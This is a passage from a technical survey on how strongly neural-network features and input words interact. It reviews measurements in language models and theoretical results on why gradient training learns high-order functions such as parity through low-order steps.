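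| Task | Gemma-3 4B, layer 22 | Mistral-7B, layer 24 | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Choosing a pronoun | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Recalling a fact | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Finding the recipient in a sentence | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Comparing numbers | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

At a tolerance of 5 percent, the median prompt has order one in 13 of these 18 cases and order two in the other five. In all 18 cases, its order is one at 10 percent and above one at 1 percent.

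### How much the pairs add

Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of features improves the predictions in all 18 cases. Ma and colleagues measure the improvement by rank fidelity, the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured outputs on new subsets, which rises on average from 0.9782 to 0.9959. The gain looks small because the additive fit is already close to the maximum of 1. Even a fit that leaves 4 percent of the variance unexplained has a Pearson correlation of $\sqrt{0.96} \approx 0.98$ with the output.

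Models with 120 randomly chosen three-feature terms in place of the pairs fit worse than the pairwise models in every case, so the improvement from adding pairs does not come merely from having more coefficients.

What remains after the pairs is probably even smaller than the reported figures. The pairwise fit has 137 coefficients, which is a lot to estimate from 256 measurements. If the higher-order terms act like random noise, estimating $p$ coefficients from $N$ measurements raises the error on new data by a factor of about $(N-1)/(N-p-1)$. Ma and colleagues repeated the fit with fewer subsets, so we can check this:

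| Subsets used for fitting | Reported pairwise residual | Expected inflation | Residual after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.07% | 7.2 | 0.42% |
| 192 | 1.52% | 3.5 | 0.43% |
| 224 | 1.10% | 2.6 | 0.43% |
| 256 | 0.92% | 2.2 | 0.42% |

The corrected value hardly changes, although the reported value falls by more than two thirds. Terms that involve three or more features therefore seem to account for about 0.4 percent of the variance across these tasks. The additive fit has only 17 coefficients, so its residual needs almost no correction.

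A small residual also limits how badly a fit can misrank subsets of features, because the fit can put two subsets in the wrong order only if its errors on them differ by at least the true difference between their outputs. The subset with the highest predicted output had a true output below the best available by 2.7 percent of the output range with additive fits, and by 0.5 percent with pairwise fits.

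### Combining steering directions

Interactions were much stronger when Ma and colleagues added features instead of removing them. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each a fixed vector added at a different layer between 12 and 30. They measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark for each of 1,024 combinations of these directions.

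| Fit | Unexplained variance | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 64% | 0.59 |
| With pairs | 39% | 0.78 |

The same correction for the number of coefficients would lower the pairwise figure to about 28 percent, which is still far more than in the removal experiments. So the effects of steering directions alone, or even in pairs, don't reliably predict their combined effect.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Steering pushes features beyond the values the prompt would produce, and it acts on many layers at once. The measured output also differs, since accuracy counts only whether the correct option has the highest score. Within single subjects, the pairwise fit predicted new combinations worse than the additive fit in five of the 14 subjects. Each subject's accuracy is based on 100 questions, so a single question can change it by one percentage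 point, which could make small smooth effects look like irregular high-order ones.

### Starting from earlier layers

An earlier starting point leaves more layers to combine the features. The table gives the median first-order residual at the earliest and latest layers that Ma and colleagues sampled:

| Task | Gemma, layers 9 → 29 | Mistral, layers 8 → 24 | Llama, layers 8 → 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
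| Copying a repeated name | 11% → 1% | 18% → 2% | 20% → 26% |
| Recalling a fact | 17% → 8% | 27% → 6% | 28% → 9% |
| Finding the recipient | 23% → 7% | 13% → 2% | 22% → 18% |

The residual falls in eight of the nine comparisons. This could mean that later autoencoders have better features, or that fewer remaining layers create fewer interactions. Rotated features again serve as a control to separate these explanations. Their residuals are larger than those of the learned features at every layer, but they also fall in eight of the nine comparisons. At least part of the decrease therefore comes from having fewer remaining layers, as the simple model of residual layers predicts.

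The number of remaining layers can't be the whole explanation, though. For name copying in Llama, the residual rose from 4.5 percent at layer 21 to 26 percent at layer 27, although only a few layers come after layer 27. Number comparison showed the same late rise, from 5.6 to 21 percent.

Interaction order is fairly low even when measured from early layers, in that additive and pairwise terms together explain most of the variance. From layer 8 of Llama, the additive fit for number comparison leaves 32 percent of the variance unexplained, and adding pairwise terms reduces this to 10 percent. Correcting for the number of coefficients would lower it further, to close to 5 percent.

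### Different measures from the input

Other researchers start from the words or image patches themselves. They hide some of them, for example by substituting a special token or an average colour, and record the output. Let $v(T)$ be the output when only the inputs in $T$ are visible. The effect of a set $S$ acting together is then

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T) .$$

This is the usual finite difference, taken with every input outside $S$ hidden. Researchers call it an AND interaction or a Harsanyi dividend, and its order is the number of inputs in $S$.

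Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, use "order" for the size of the context instead. They take the interaction of two inputs $i$ and $j$ and average it over all sets of $m$ other visible inputs:

$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \underset{|T| = m}{\text{average}}\big[v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)\big] .$$

The measures can describe the same function very differently. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three inputs are visible:

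| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of variance | 75% at order one, 25% at order three |
| AND interactions | 0 for each single input, 1 for each pair, −2 for all three |
| Pair interaction by context size | 1 with the third input hidden, −1 with it visible |

This function is mostly additive by variance, but it has no single-input effects when decomposed into AND interactions. Anyone claiming that "low-order interactions dominate" therefore needs to specify the measure.

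### Weak interactions in medium-sized contexts

Deng and colleagues measured $I^{(m)}$ in image classifiers and in small networks trained on tabular data. They used the log-odds of the correct class as the output and divided each image into 16 × 16 patches. The average strength of the pair interactions was high when fewer than about 10 percent or more than about 90 percent of the other inputs were visible, and low near 50 percent. The curve had this U shape throughout training. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* also reports the same pattern for vision transformers, language transformers and networks that process 3D point clouds.

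The curve shows that these networks have interactions among more than two inputs. If a network's function contained only single-input and pair terms, the interaction of a pair would be the same in every context, and the curve would be flat.

Deng and colleagues conclude that networks have trouble learning interactions of intermediate complexity. But medium-sized sets can have joint effects even when the average interaction in medium-sized contexts is weak, because positive and negative interactions cancel before the researchers take absolute values. Suppose the output is the parity of four patches out of several hundred. The interaction between any two of these patches is −2 when the other two are both hidden or both visible, and +2 when exactly one of them is visible. In very small or very large contexts, the average is close to −2. With half of all patches visible, the two cases are about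 equally common, so the average is close to zero. This function produces a U-shaped curve even though its only joint term has order four.

The strong interactions in large contexts also contribute less to the output than the curve suggests. Deng and colleagues prove that the output on the full input is a weighted sum of the pair interactions and the individual effects of inputs. The weight of $I^{(m)}$ is proportional to $n-1-m$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the number in the context. An interaction whose context contains 90 percent of the inputs therefore counts about a ninth as much as an equally strong one whose context contains 10 percent.

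### Interactions layer by layer

In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tracked AND interactions between input patches or words through successive layers. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier on the network's features and computed the interactions in its log-odds. They also included OR interactions, which take effect when any member of a set is visible. The order of either kind is the number of patches or words in the set.

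Most networks encoded low-order interactions more strongly than high-order ones. In small image classifiers, only about 22 interactions per handwritten digit and 46 per CIFAR-10 photo were more than 5 percent as strong as the strongest one. The classifiers for early layers had fewer high-order interactions than those for later layers, as one would expect if depth builds them up.

The early and middle layers contained most of the interactions that the final output used, along with many that it did not. Later layers mainly removed the unused ones. In ResNet-20, an image classifier, the later layers mostly dropped high-order interactions without adding new ones. Extra depth can therefore lower the order of the interactions a network passes on, even though it raises the maximum possible order.

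The method favours simple descriptions in some respects. Of the many ways to divide an output into AND and OR effects, Cheng and colleagues choose the one with the smallest total strength of interactions. They also let the fit adjust each output by up to 4 percent of the range between the outputs for the fully visible and fully hidden input. A linear classifier detects only what is linearly readable at a layer, so an interaction that seems to appear late may have been present in an earlier layer in another form.

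### Searching among hundreds of words

Long prompts have too many sets of words to check every one. A 100-word prompt has about 79 million sets of up to five words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds the important sets without listing them all, for prompts of up to about 1,000 words. It treats the model's output as a function of which words are hidden and looks for the largest coefficients in that function's Fourier expansion.

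The method chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into 256 groups and each measurement gives the sum of one group. If a single large coefficient dominates a group, the sum is close to its value. To identify the coefficient's set of words, the method repeats the measurements with the same words switched in every mask, from hidden to visible or the reverse. The coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched words. For example, switching words 1 and 2 flips the sign for the set {1, 3} but not for {1, 2}. After enough switches, the pattern of signs identifies the set, and an error-correcting code makes this reliable despite noise from smaller coefficients.

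Some of the interactions are easy to interpret. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" have a positive joint effect. In a prompt with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. GPT-4o mini usually gave the wrong answer to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. One interaction that pushed it towards this answer was among "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley".

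SPEX can't show that interactions among more than five words are absent. Its error-correcting code corrects at most five errors, and each word in a set counts as one error, so the method is only guaranteed to find sets of up to five words. Kang and colleagues chose this limit because most of the important sets they found had fewer than five words. Any interactions the method misses lower the share of variance it explains on new random masks, so that share provides an independent check.

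In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran SPEX on 20 examples from a movie-review task and an image-caption task until it explained more than 90 percent of the variance. If they kept the limit of five on interaction order, these functions have order five or less at a tolerance of 10 percent. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of much larger fits, even for reviews of 256 to 512 words, which contain tens of thousands of word pairs. Additive fits were clearly worse and stopped improving as the number of masks grew, so the order was usually above one.

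### High-order terms with low-order parts

Butler and colleagues also found that when a set of inputs has one of the largest coefficients, on average more than 80 percent of the sets formed by removing one input from it do too. They use this pattern to search for large coefficients with decision trees, which add one input at a time. This search needs about a tenth as many runs of the model as SPEX.

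This percentage is less informative than it looks because it includes single words. Removing the only word from a set leaves the empty set, which stands for the constant term and is usually on the list. A purely additive function with 100 important words would therefore score about 100 percent, even though it has no interactions. To know how strongly interactions follow the pattern, we would need the percentage for sets of two or more words.

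Tree-based searches can also miss interactions in which no smaller set of the inputs has an effect by itself. In a simulation by Butler and colleagues with ten isolated five-input terms, the trees performed poorly. A network that computed a parity of several words would be hard for them for the same reason. The original 80 percent figure avoids this problem because it comes from SPEX, which does not build up sets step by step.

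### Attention heads as inputs

The same method can treat internal parts of a model as its inputs. Butler and colleagues took three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a time, switched off random sets of their 96 attention heads, and measured accuracy on 120 questions about US history. Interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for a much larger share of the fitted function in the last three layers than in the first three.

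Sparse autoencoder features usually showed the opposite trend, with smaller residuals at later layers. The comparison is loose because the inputs and output scores both differ. Heads in the same layer also can't receive each other's outputs, so their joint effects must arise in later steps, in the scoring or in the intervention.

When Butler and colleagues removed heads, they scaled up the remaining ones in that layer to compensate, which itself creates some interactions within the layer. Suppose a layer has only two heads, and each contributes 1 to a sum. With both on, the sum is 2. With one on, scaling doubles its contribution, so the sum is still 2, and with both off, it is 0. The interaction is $2 - 2 - 2 + 0 = -2$, although the layer only adds. The researchers used the same scaling at every depth, so it can't explain the increase by itself, but it makes the within-layer share hard to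 interpret.

### Masking around one prompt

Most of these measurements compare a prompt only with damaged versions of itself, not with all the other texts the model could receive, so they can miss most of a function's order. For example, suppose a network computes the parity of eight bits, and hiding a bit sets it to 0. If the input is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, hiding any of the last six bits changes nothing. The measured function therefore has order two because it depends only on the first two bits, although the network's function has order eight.

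The replacement value matters for the same reason. If hidden bits were replaced with 1 instead, the same input would appear to have order six. Average pixels and special tokens are less extreme choices, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can also introduce biases.

Random masking can also nearly hide a joint effect that needs many inputs at once. Suppose each of ten words adds 0.1 to a score when visible, and all ten together add another 1. On the full prompt the score is 2, and half of it comes from the ten-word term. But if each word is hidden half the time, all ten are visible in only one mask in 1,024. An additive fit then leaves less than 4 percent of the variance unexplained, so the order is one at a tolerance of 5 percent.

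A fit can therefore do well on random masks and still misdescribe the full prompt, which is the input people usually want explained, so it is useful to also run tests that start from the full prompt. Butler and colleagues used their fits to choose a few parts of the full prompt to remove. Removing the parts chosen by fits with interactions changed the output over 20 percent more than removing those chosen by additive fits.

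Smaller interventions make functions look even simpler. Ma and colleagues, for example, removed only half of each feature's contribution. If a smooth function's inputs change by half as much, the effect of each single input roughly halves, but the interaction between two inputs shrinks to about a quarter. The variance from the interaction therefore falls by about a factor of four relative to the variance from the single effects.

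### The output scale

Most of the studies score a model by log-odds, by a difference between two token scores, or by the logarithm of a probability. Researchers would often find more interaction if they measured the probability itself or whether the answer is correct. Suppose two features each add 3 to the log-odds of the correct answer, which start at −5, and the model answers correctly when the log-odds are above 0:

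| Features present | Log-odds | Probability | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −5 | 0.7% | No |
| One | −2 | 12% | No |
| Both | 1 | 73% | Yes |
| **Pair's share of variance** | 0% | 19% | 33% |

Every column uses the same network and intervention. The two features don't interact on the log-odds scale, but correctness is an AND of them.

The effect can be much larger with more inputs. If each of ten sentences doubles the probability of an answer, the probability is a product of ten factors and has order ten, but its logarithm is a sum and has order one. This matters for the question-answering tests in *SPEX*, which use the log-perplexity of the original answer, an average of log-probabilities over its tokens.

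Both scales are valid. Log-odds are closer to the quantities a network adds up internally, so they suit questions about mechanism. To predict which answer the model will give, one needs the interaction order of the final choice.

### A few inputs out of many

The measured order cannot exceed the number of inputs that vary. If 15 of the 16 inputs to an AND stay on, the output depends only on the remaining input and has order one. Ma and colleagues vary 16 features and leave the others at their normal values, so any interaction between one of the 16 and a fixed feature counts as part of a single-feature effect.

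They tested how much the number of features matters by repeating some experiments with 6 to 20. The first two columns are for Gemma-3 1B, and the steering experiment used fewer combinations than the main one:

| Features varied | Comparing numbers | Copying a name | Steering, by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.6% | 2.1% | 26% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 2.3% | 66% |
| 16 | 8.2% | 3.0% | 78% |
| 20 | 8.7% | 3.2% | 79% |

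The unexplained share grows with the number of features, but more slowly towards the end of the range. We cannot infer from these results what would happen if hundreds of features varied at once.

When researchers treat a whole sentence or image patch as one input, any interaction among the words or pixels inside it counts as a single-input effect. So the three-sentence interaction that Kang and colleagues found could involve dozens of words.

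### Features that already contain an interaction

A single learned feature can already include a joint effect before interaction order is measured. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Starbucks", which a standard sparse autoencoder may represent with its own feature. Any effect of that feature then has order one. PolySAE's product terms can instead combine the features for "star" and "coffee" to produce a direction that neither provides alone. Measured in terms of those two features, the effect of the same concept would have order two.

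The product terms did not clearly improve reconstruction accuracy, but simple classifiers trained on the resulting features improved by about 8 percent on average. The strength of the learned interactions had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the features occur together, so the terms capture more than common pairs. However, they describe how features combine to form an activation and don't measure how those features interact in later layers.

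Training can also push a dictionary towards features that interact less. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, the largest feature at each MLP neuron supplied on average 30 percent of the total feature input to that neuron, ignoring signs. A penalty on the other features raised this share to 80 percent but increased the reconstruction error by about a fifth. With a weaker penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63 percent of the performance achieved with all features, compared with 10 percent without a penalty. The language model was the same throughout, so the lower interaction came entirely from the choice of features. These results are for one layer at a time, and the performance the crosscoder recovered with all its features fell sharply with depth, from over 90 percent in the first layer to 13 percent in the last.

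## Why would training find low-order steps towards a high-order target?

Gradient training finds a chain of low-order steps most easily when the result of each step is correlated with the label, because each layer can then pick up a signal before the later layers work. Some targets, such as parity, have low-order steps without this correlation. A tree of XORs computes parity in pairwise steps, but no single XOR inside the tree helps predict the answer. Compositional sparsity guarantees that a network with low-order steps exists for every efficiently computable function, but training may still fail to find it.

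### Parity of hidden bits

Suppose the label is the parity of an unknown subset of the $d$ input bits, such as $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ with bits coded as $\pm1$. An XOR tree could start by computing $x_1x_2$. Different products of random bits are uncorrelated, so $x_1x_2$ has zero correlation with the label, as does every other product except the label itself. A first layer that happens to compute $x_1x_2$ therefore does not reduce the loss until later layers use it correctly.

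Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, prove that the gradient contains almost no information about which parity is the target. The gradient is the list of slopes of the error with respect to each weight $w$. If $p(x)$ is the network's output and $h(x)$ the label, the only part of the slope of $\tfrac12(p-h)^2$ that depends on the label is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[h(x)\,\frac{\partial p(x)}{\partial w}\right].$$

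When $h$ is a parity, this average is (up to its sign) one Fourier coefficient of $\partial p/\partial w$. The squared coefficients for all $2^d$ parities sum to the mean square of $\partial p/\partial w$, so each parity's share is $1/2^d$ on average. If the mean squares for all the weights sum to $G^2$, the gradient's variance across target parities is at most $G^2/2^d$. This bound holds for every architecture, including deep ones that could easily represent the XOR tree.

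For 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most about $G/32{,}768$. Sampling noise in a batch of 1,000 examples is of order $G/32$, about a thousand times larger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU units, which is wide enough to represent any parity. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

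The examples contain enough information to identify the unknown set of bits. Each one gives a linear equation about the set, modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can find it from about $d$ examples in about $d^3$ steps. Kim and Suzuki (2024) point out in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that more examples can make parity harder for gradient descent, because the method uses only an average over them.

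### Parity without intermediate signals

Gradient descent can learn parities of a few hidden bits. Barak and colleagues (*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, 2022) trained various networks on the parity of $k$ bits out of $n$, and on small problems the networks succeeded after roughly $n^{O(k)}$ steps. For comparison, 30 bits have 4,060 subsets of three and about 30 million subsets of ten. The error stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly, although the weights make steady progress throughout.

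This progress can come from a difference between the slopes for relevant and irrelevant bits. For a unit $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, the slope for the weight on $x_i$ depends on the label through the average of $h(x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x_i$. If $x_i$ is one of the $k$ hidden bits, multiplying $h$ by $x_i$ cancels that bit and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits. Otherwise the product has $k+1$ bits. The slopes for relevant and irrelevant bits are therefore Fourier coefficients of $\sigma'(w\cdot x)$ at levels $k-1$ and $k+1$, which usually differ in size. Barak and colleagues show that training gradually amplifies this gap.

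This route strengthens all the hidden bits in the same unit, which can then take a single step of order $k$ without needing the XOR of two bits. So gradient descent may learn a parity without learning the low-order version.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) shows that networks can learn parities of any size in polynomial time, using very small batches and a carefully constructed starting point that does not depend on the target. Parity is therefore not impossible for gradient methods in general. But the result is weak evidence about ordinary training. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) explains that constructions of this kind assign different jobs to different parts of the network so that it emulates another learning algorithm.

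### The staircase property

A high-order term becomes much easier to learn if the target also contains its lower-order parts. Consider

$$g(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 .$$

In the networks that Abbe and colleagues analyse, each unit squares a weighted sum and adds a bias. One such unit can multiply two inputs, since

$$\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - 1 = x_1x_2 .$$

Training can find the $x_1$ term first because the target's correlation with $x_1$ is 1. The remaining error is $x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. If a unit already depends on $x_1$, the slope for its weight on another input $x_j$ is proportional to the average of the remaining error times $x_1x_j$. That average is 1 for $j=2$ and 0 for every other $j$, so the unit adds $x_2$ and learns to compute $x_1x_2$. A unit in the next layer that uses this product adds $x_3$ in the same way.

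If the target is $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, the average of the target times $x_ix_j$ is zero for every pair, and this process cannot start.

Low-order steps reduce the search by an amount that grows quickly with the order of the target. To find a product of ten bits among 30 without any hints, a learner may have to consider 30 million sets of ten. If it can add one bit at a time, it has 30 candidates for the first bit, 29 for the second and so on, or 255 in total.

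The general definition requires that for every term with at least two inputs, the target also contains a term with exactly one of those inputs removed. All nonzero coefficients must be between $1/M$ and $M$ in absolute value. Abbe and colleagues prove that a network with random sparse connections can learn any such function in time polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of terms and $M$. Their proof uses a procedure that trains the network one layer at a time, and one unit at a time within each layer.

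They also tested an ordinary residual network with five ReLU layers, trained by stochastic gradient descent on 30 input bits. It learned the ten-term staircase $x_1 + x_1x_2 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$ almost perfectly, but the same network made no progress when trained on the last term alone. The staircase terms appeared in the network's output in order of increasing degree, as the theory predicts. Because these terms describe the end-to-end function, the experiment shows the order in which the network learned them, but not which steps the trained layers take.

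The low steps seem to be essential. If a staircase on all $n$ bits is missing its lower terms, an algorithm can start from the product of all the bits, which is always present, and work downwards, but Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary networks trained by gradient descent can't do this.

Butler and colleagues found that large interactions in language models usually come with large interactions among subsets of the same inputs, which resembles a staircase. However, this finding describes trained models' outputs around single prompts. To explain how the models learned, we would need the same property in the training labels.

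### Deep quadratic networks

Each step of the staircase raises the order by one, although a pairwise step could double it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, had earlier proved a result for targets whose order doubles at each layer. Their target is a network in which each unit squares a weighted sum of earlier features, so layer $\ell$ has degree $2^\ell$. The label is a weighted sum of the outputs of all the layers.

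A network of the same form, trained with a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, can learn this target with time and examples polynomial in the number of inputs $d$. Any kernel method needs at least $d^{\Omega(2^L)}$ examples or steps for an $L$-layer target. A kernel method fits the label with a set of functions fixed before any labels are used, so it has to search the space of high-degree products directly. The deep network can fit a degree-4 approximation first, then use the features it learned to fit a degree-8 one, and so on.

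As with the staircase, this works because the label contains the intermediate results. Allen-Zhu and Li also require each layer to contribute much less to the label than the one before, which they call an information gap. They find a similar pattern in image classification. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, a network with two hidden layers classifies over 75 percent of images correctly, while going from seven layers to eight raises accuracy by less than one percentage point.

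The theorem covers only networks that are very shallow relative to their input size $d$. The number of layers must grow more slowly than $\log\log d$, and $\log_2\log_2 d$ is only 4.3 when $d$ is a million.

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the layers have to learn together. In their example, the useful intermediate result is $u = x_1^4 + 2x_2^4$, and the target is

$$u + 0.1\,(u + x_3^2)^2 .$$

But a lower layer trained alone is optimized for the best degree-4 fit to the whole target. In that fit, the square of $x_1^2 + 0.32\,x_3^2$ could replace $x_1^4$, which mixes $x_3$ into a feature that should not contain it. Once a higher layer learns the last term of the target, that term no longer contributes to the error, and further training can remove $x_3$ from the lower layer. In their image experiments, training the layers one at a time gave much worse accuracy than training them together, and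 for moderately wide networks the accuracy stopped improving after the third layer.

### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

The theorems on staircases and quadratic networks assume a target of a special form. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, instead propose a procedure that can run on any labelled data and that approximates early gradient training. Let $z$ be the vector of current features, which at the start is the input itself, and let $y$ be the label, shifted so that its average is zero. For each layer, the procedure has these steps:

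1. Compute the matrix $C = \frac1n\sum_\mu y_\mu\, z_\mu z_\mu^T$ from the $n$ examples. Its entry for features $i$ and $j$ is the average of the label times $z_iz_j$.
2. Find the eigenvectors of $C$ with the largest absolute eigenvalues. For a unit vector $v$, the number $v^TCv$ is the average of $y\,(v\cdot z)^2$, so these are the directions whose squares correlate most strongly with the label. Add the direction $\frac1n\sum_\mu y_\mu z_\mu$, which has the strongest linear correlation.
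3. Keep only the components $g$ of $z$ along these directions, and compute new features $\sigma(Rg)$, where $R$ is a fixed random matrix and $\sigma$ a nonlinear function.
4. Use the new features as $z$ in the next layer.

After the last layer, a linear fit predicts the label.

If the label is $x_1x_2$, the two entries of $C$ for this pair are 1 and the rest are 0. The leading directions are $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. The square of the first is $1 + x_1x_2$, so a linear fit can recover the label after a suitable nonlinear step. For a parity of three or more bits, $C$ and the linear correlation are both zero, so the first step finds no useful direction, however much data there is.

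The procedure can even fail on the staircase. For $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, the first layer finds signals that involve only $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the layer keeps only those directions, it discards $x_3$, and the next layer can't recover it. Residual connections would keep $x_3$ available, but the derivation by Dandi and colleagues is for networks without them.

The connection to gradient descent comes from small weights. While the network's output is still close to zero, the update to a unit with weights $w$ is proportional to the average of $y\,\sigma'(w\cdot z)\,z$. Expanding $\sigma'$ around zero gives

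$$\sigma'(0)\,\frac1n\sum_\mu y_\mu z_\mu \;+\; \sigma''(0)\,C\,w \;+\; \dots$$

The first term is the linear correlation, and the second contains the matrix $C$. The third involves products of three features and the square of the weights. If $w\cdot z$ is about 0.01, each term is about a hundred times smaller than the one before, unless the derivatives or correlations differ greatly. Repeated updates with $C$ make the weights grow exponentially along its leading eigenvectors, and the procedure imitates this growth by selecting those eigenvectors.

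Dandi and colleagues prove this approximation for layers trained briefly and one at a time, with each layer starting from much smaller weights than the one before. The proof also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, although most of their experiments use it.

They give a second argument that doesn't depend on the size of the weights. With $m$ independent features there are about $m^k$ products of order $k$, so a random starting direction has a squared overlap of about $1/m^k$ with any particular combination of them. Averaged over the data, high-order signals should therefore be faint at the start of training. On CIFAR-10, the median squared correlation between the label and order-$k$ functions of many random directions fell as $k$ rose. The median would miss a strong high-order signal in one particular direction, however.

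"Low-degree" here describes the correlations that select the features. The resulting layer, $\sigma(Rg)$, can have any order, like any other thresholded sum. The theory gives a reason for training to start from pairwise signals, but the steps in the trained network could still have high order.

### A target with two levels

The benefit of working layer by layer is clearest in a model with known hidden features. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) takes $d$ independent Gaussian inputs and defines $d^e$ hidden features, each a random quadratic function of the inputs. In the simplest case, the label is a random quadratic function of these features, so it has degree four in the inputs although each level has degree two.

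A fixed kernel needs on the order of $d^4$ examples because it fits the label as a general degree-four function, which has about $d^4/24$ coefficients. The layered method first learns the hidden features. There are $d^e$ of them, each with about $d^2/2$ coefficients, so based on the parameter count, this step should need about $d^{2+e}$ examples. The second level then has only about $d^{2e}$ coefficients, so it needs far less data.

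With a single hidden feature, the saving is even larger. Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks*, study a polynomial of degree $q$ applied to one feature of degree $k$. Layerwise gradient descent needs about $d^k$ examples, compared with $d^{kq}$ for a kernel. The table compares the two models for quadratic features and $d = 100$, ignoring constant factors:

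| Hidden features | Fixed kernel | Layer by layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $d^4$ = 100 million | $d^2$ = 10,000 |
| 10 ($e = 1/2$) | $d^4$ = 100 million | $d^{2.5}$ = 100,000 |

Kernels are a weak baseline because they learn no features. *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2023) makes a stricter comparison, between three-layer and two-layer networks. It constructs a target that a three-layer network learns efficiently by first finding a quadratic feature, and proves that two-layer networks can't learn it efficiently.

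The $d^{2+e}$ figure is only partly proved. Dandi and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that their method provably recovers the hidden features at this scale, relying on a theorem by Tabanelli and colleagues. The November version of that paper states the theorem only for $e$ below 1/3. It also controls the matrix only along the true hidden features, which the learner doesn't know, and only conjectures that those features can be recovered from data.

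Simulations support the conjecture beyond the proved range. With $e = 1/2$ and between 80 and 140 inputs, the prediction error fell when the number of examples was near $d^{2.5}$, and the learned features began to match the hidden ones at the same point. With 100 inputs and a million examples, ten eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest, one for each hidden feature.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

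Dandi and colleagues tested Neural LoFi by using it to sort CIFAR-10 photos into animals and vehicles. It made fewer errors than a linear fit or a network with random features. It also matched or beat gradient descent when there were few examples or few training steps, but with more of both, gradient descent did better.

Two other tests examine the mechanism more directly. The theory predicts how many examples each direction needs before it stands out from the noise. The researchers computed directions from random subsets of the data and compared them with those from all 60,000 images. The match improved sharply near the predicted numbers of examples. However, they describe the prediction as qualitative, and it uses quantities measured on the full dataset.

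In the second test, they compared the LoFi features with those of a four-layer network trained by gradient descent. When they trained the network one layer at a time, each layer moved towards the corresponding LoFi features during its own training, then stayed roughly stable. When they trained all layers together, these clean stages disappeared. This is what one would expect if the layers correct each other, as Allen-Zhu and Li argue. Dandi and colleagues list such corrections as future work.

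The image tests show that correlations with pairs of features find useful directions in a two-class problem. They do not measure interaction order. A network could use such directions and still combine many of them in one later step.

This work gives good reason to expect training to build on low-order signals when a target's intermediate results correlate with the label, at least with small initial weights and layerwise training. Large language models differ in most of these respects. They train all layers jointly, have residual connections and use attention, which Dandi and colleagues leave to future work. The theory also describes only early training, and a language model's features could change long afterwards.

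Language models may have far more low-order signals to start from than a model whose label is a single number. With a single number, the linear correlation gives one direction per layer. With $c$ outputs it can give up to $c$ directions, and a language model predicts one of many thousands of tokens. This may help language models, but we would have to measure whether these signals lead to the intermediate features that the model needs.

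### Training on intermediate steps

A target without natural intermediate signals becomes easier to learn if the training data supplies them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed networks sets of images, each image containing a line that slopes up or down. The label for a set was the parity of the slopes. They trained some networks on this label alone and others with an additional label for the slope in each image. The networks with the extra labels learned much faster, and they were trained for only 2,500 steps, compared with 20,000 for the others. Once the sets were large enough, the networks without extra labels made no progress.

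Written reasoning steps can do the same for a transformer. Kim and Suzuki prove that parity becomes efficiently learnable when the training data includes partial parities. Each partial result is the XOR of two earlier values, so the model can learn every step from a pairwise signal. At test time the model still has to write out the steps.

*Learning through Internalization* (2026) removes this requirement. It studies a simplified one-layer transformer that first learns a hidden parity from examples with reasoning steps. Training then deletes these steps one at a time, starting with the earliest, until the model must answer directly. The paper proves that the model succeeds, although learning to do this from scratch is believed to be computationally hard.

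In the final model, a single unit can output the parity of the hidden bits by adding them up, because the model's nonlinear function is 0 at every even integer and 1 at every odd one. That unit's order is the number of hidden bits, and the model has no chain of pairwise steps. Training can therefore use low-order steps to find a function and then replace them with one high-order step.

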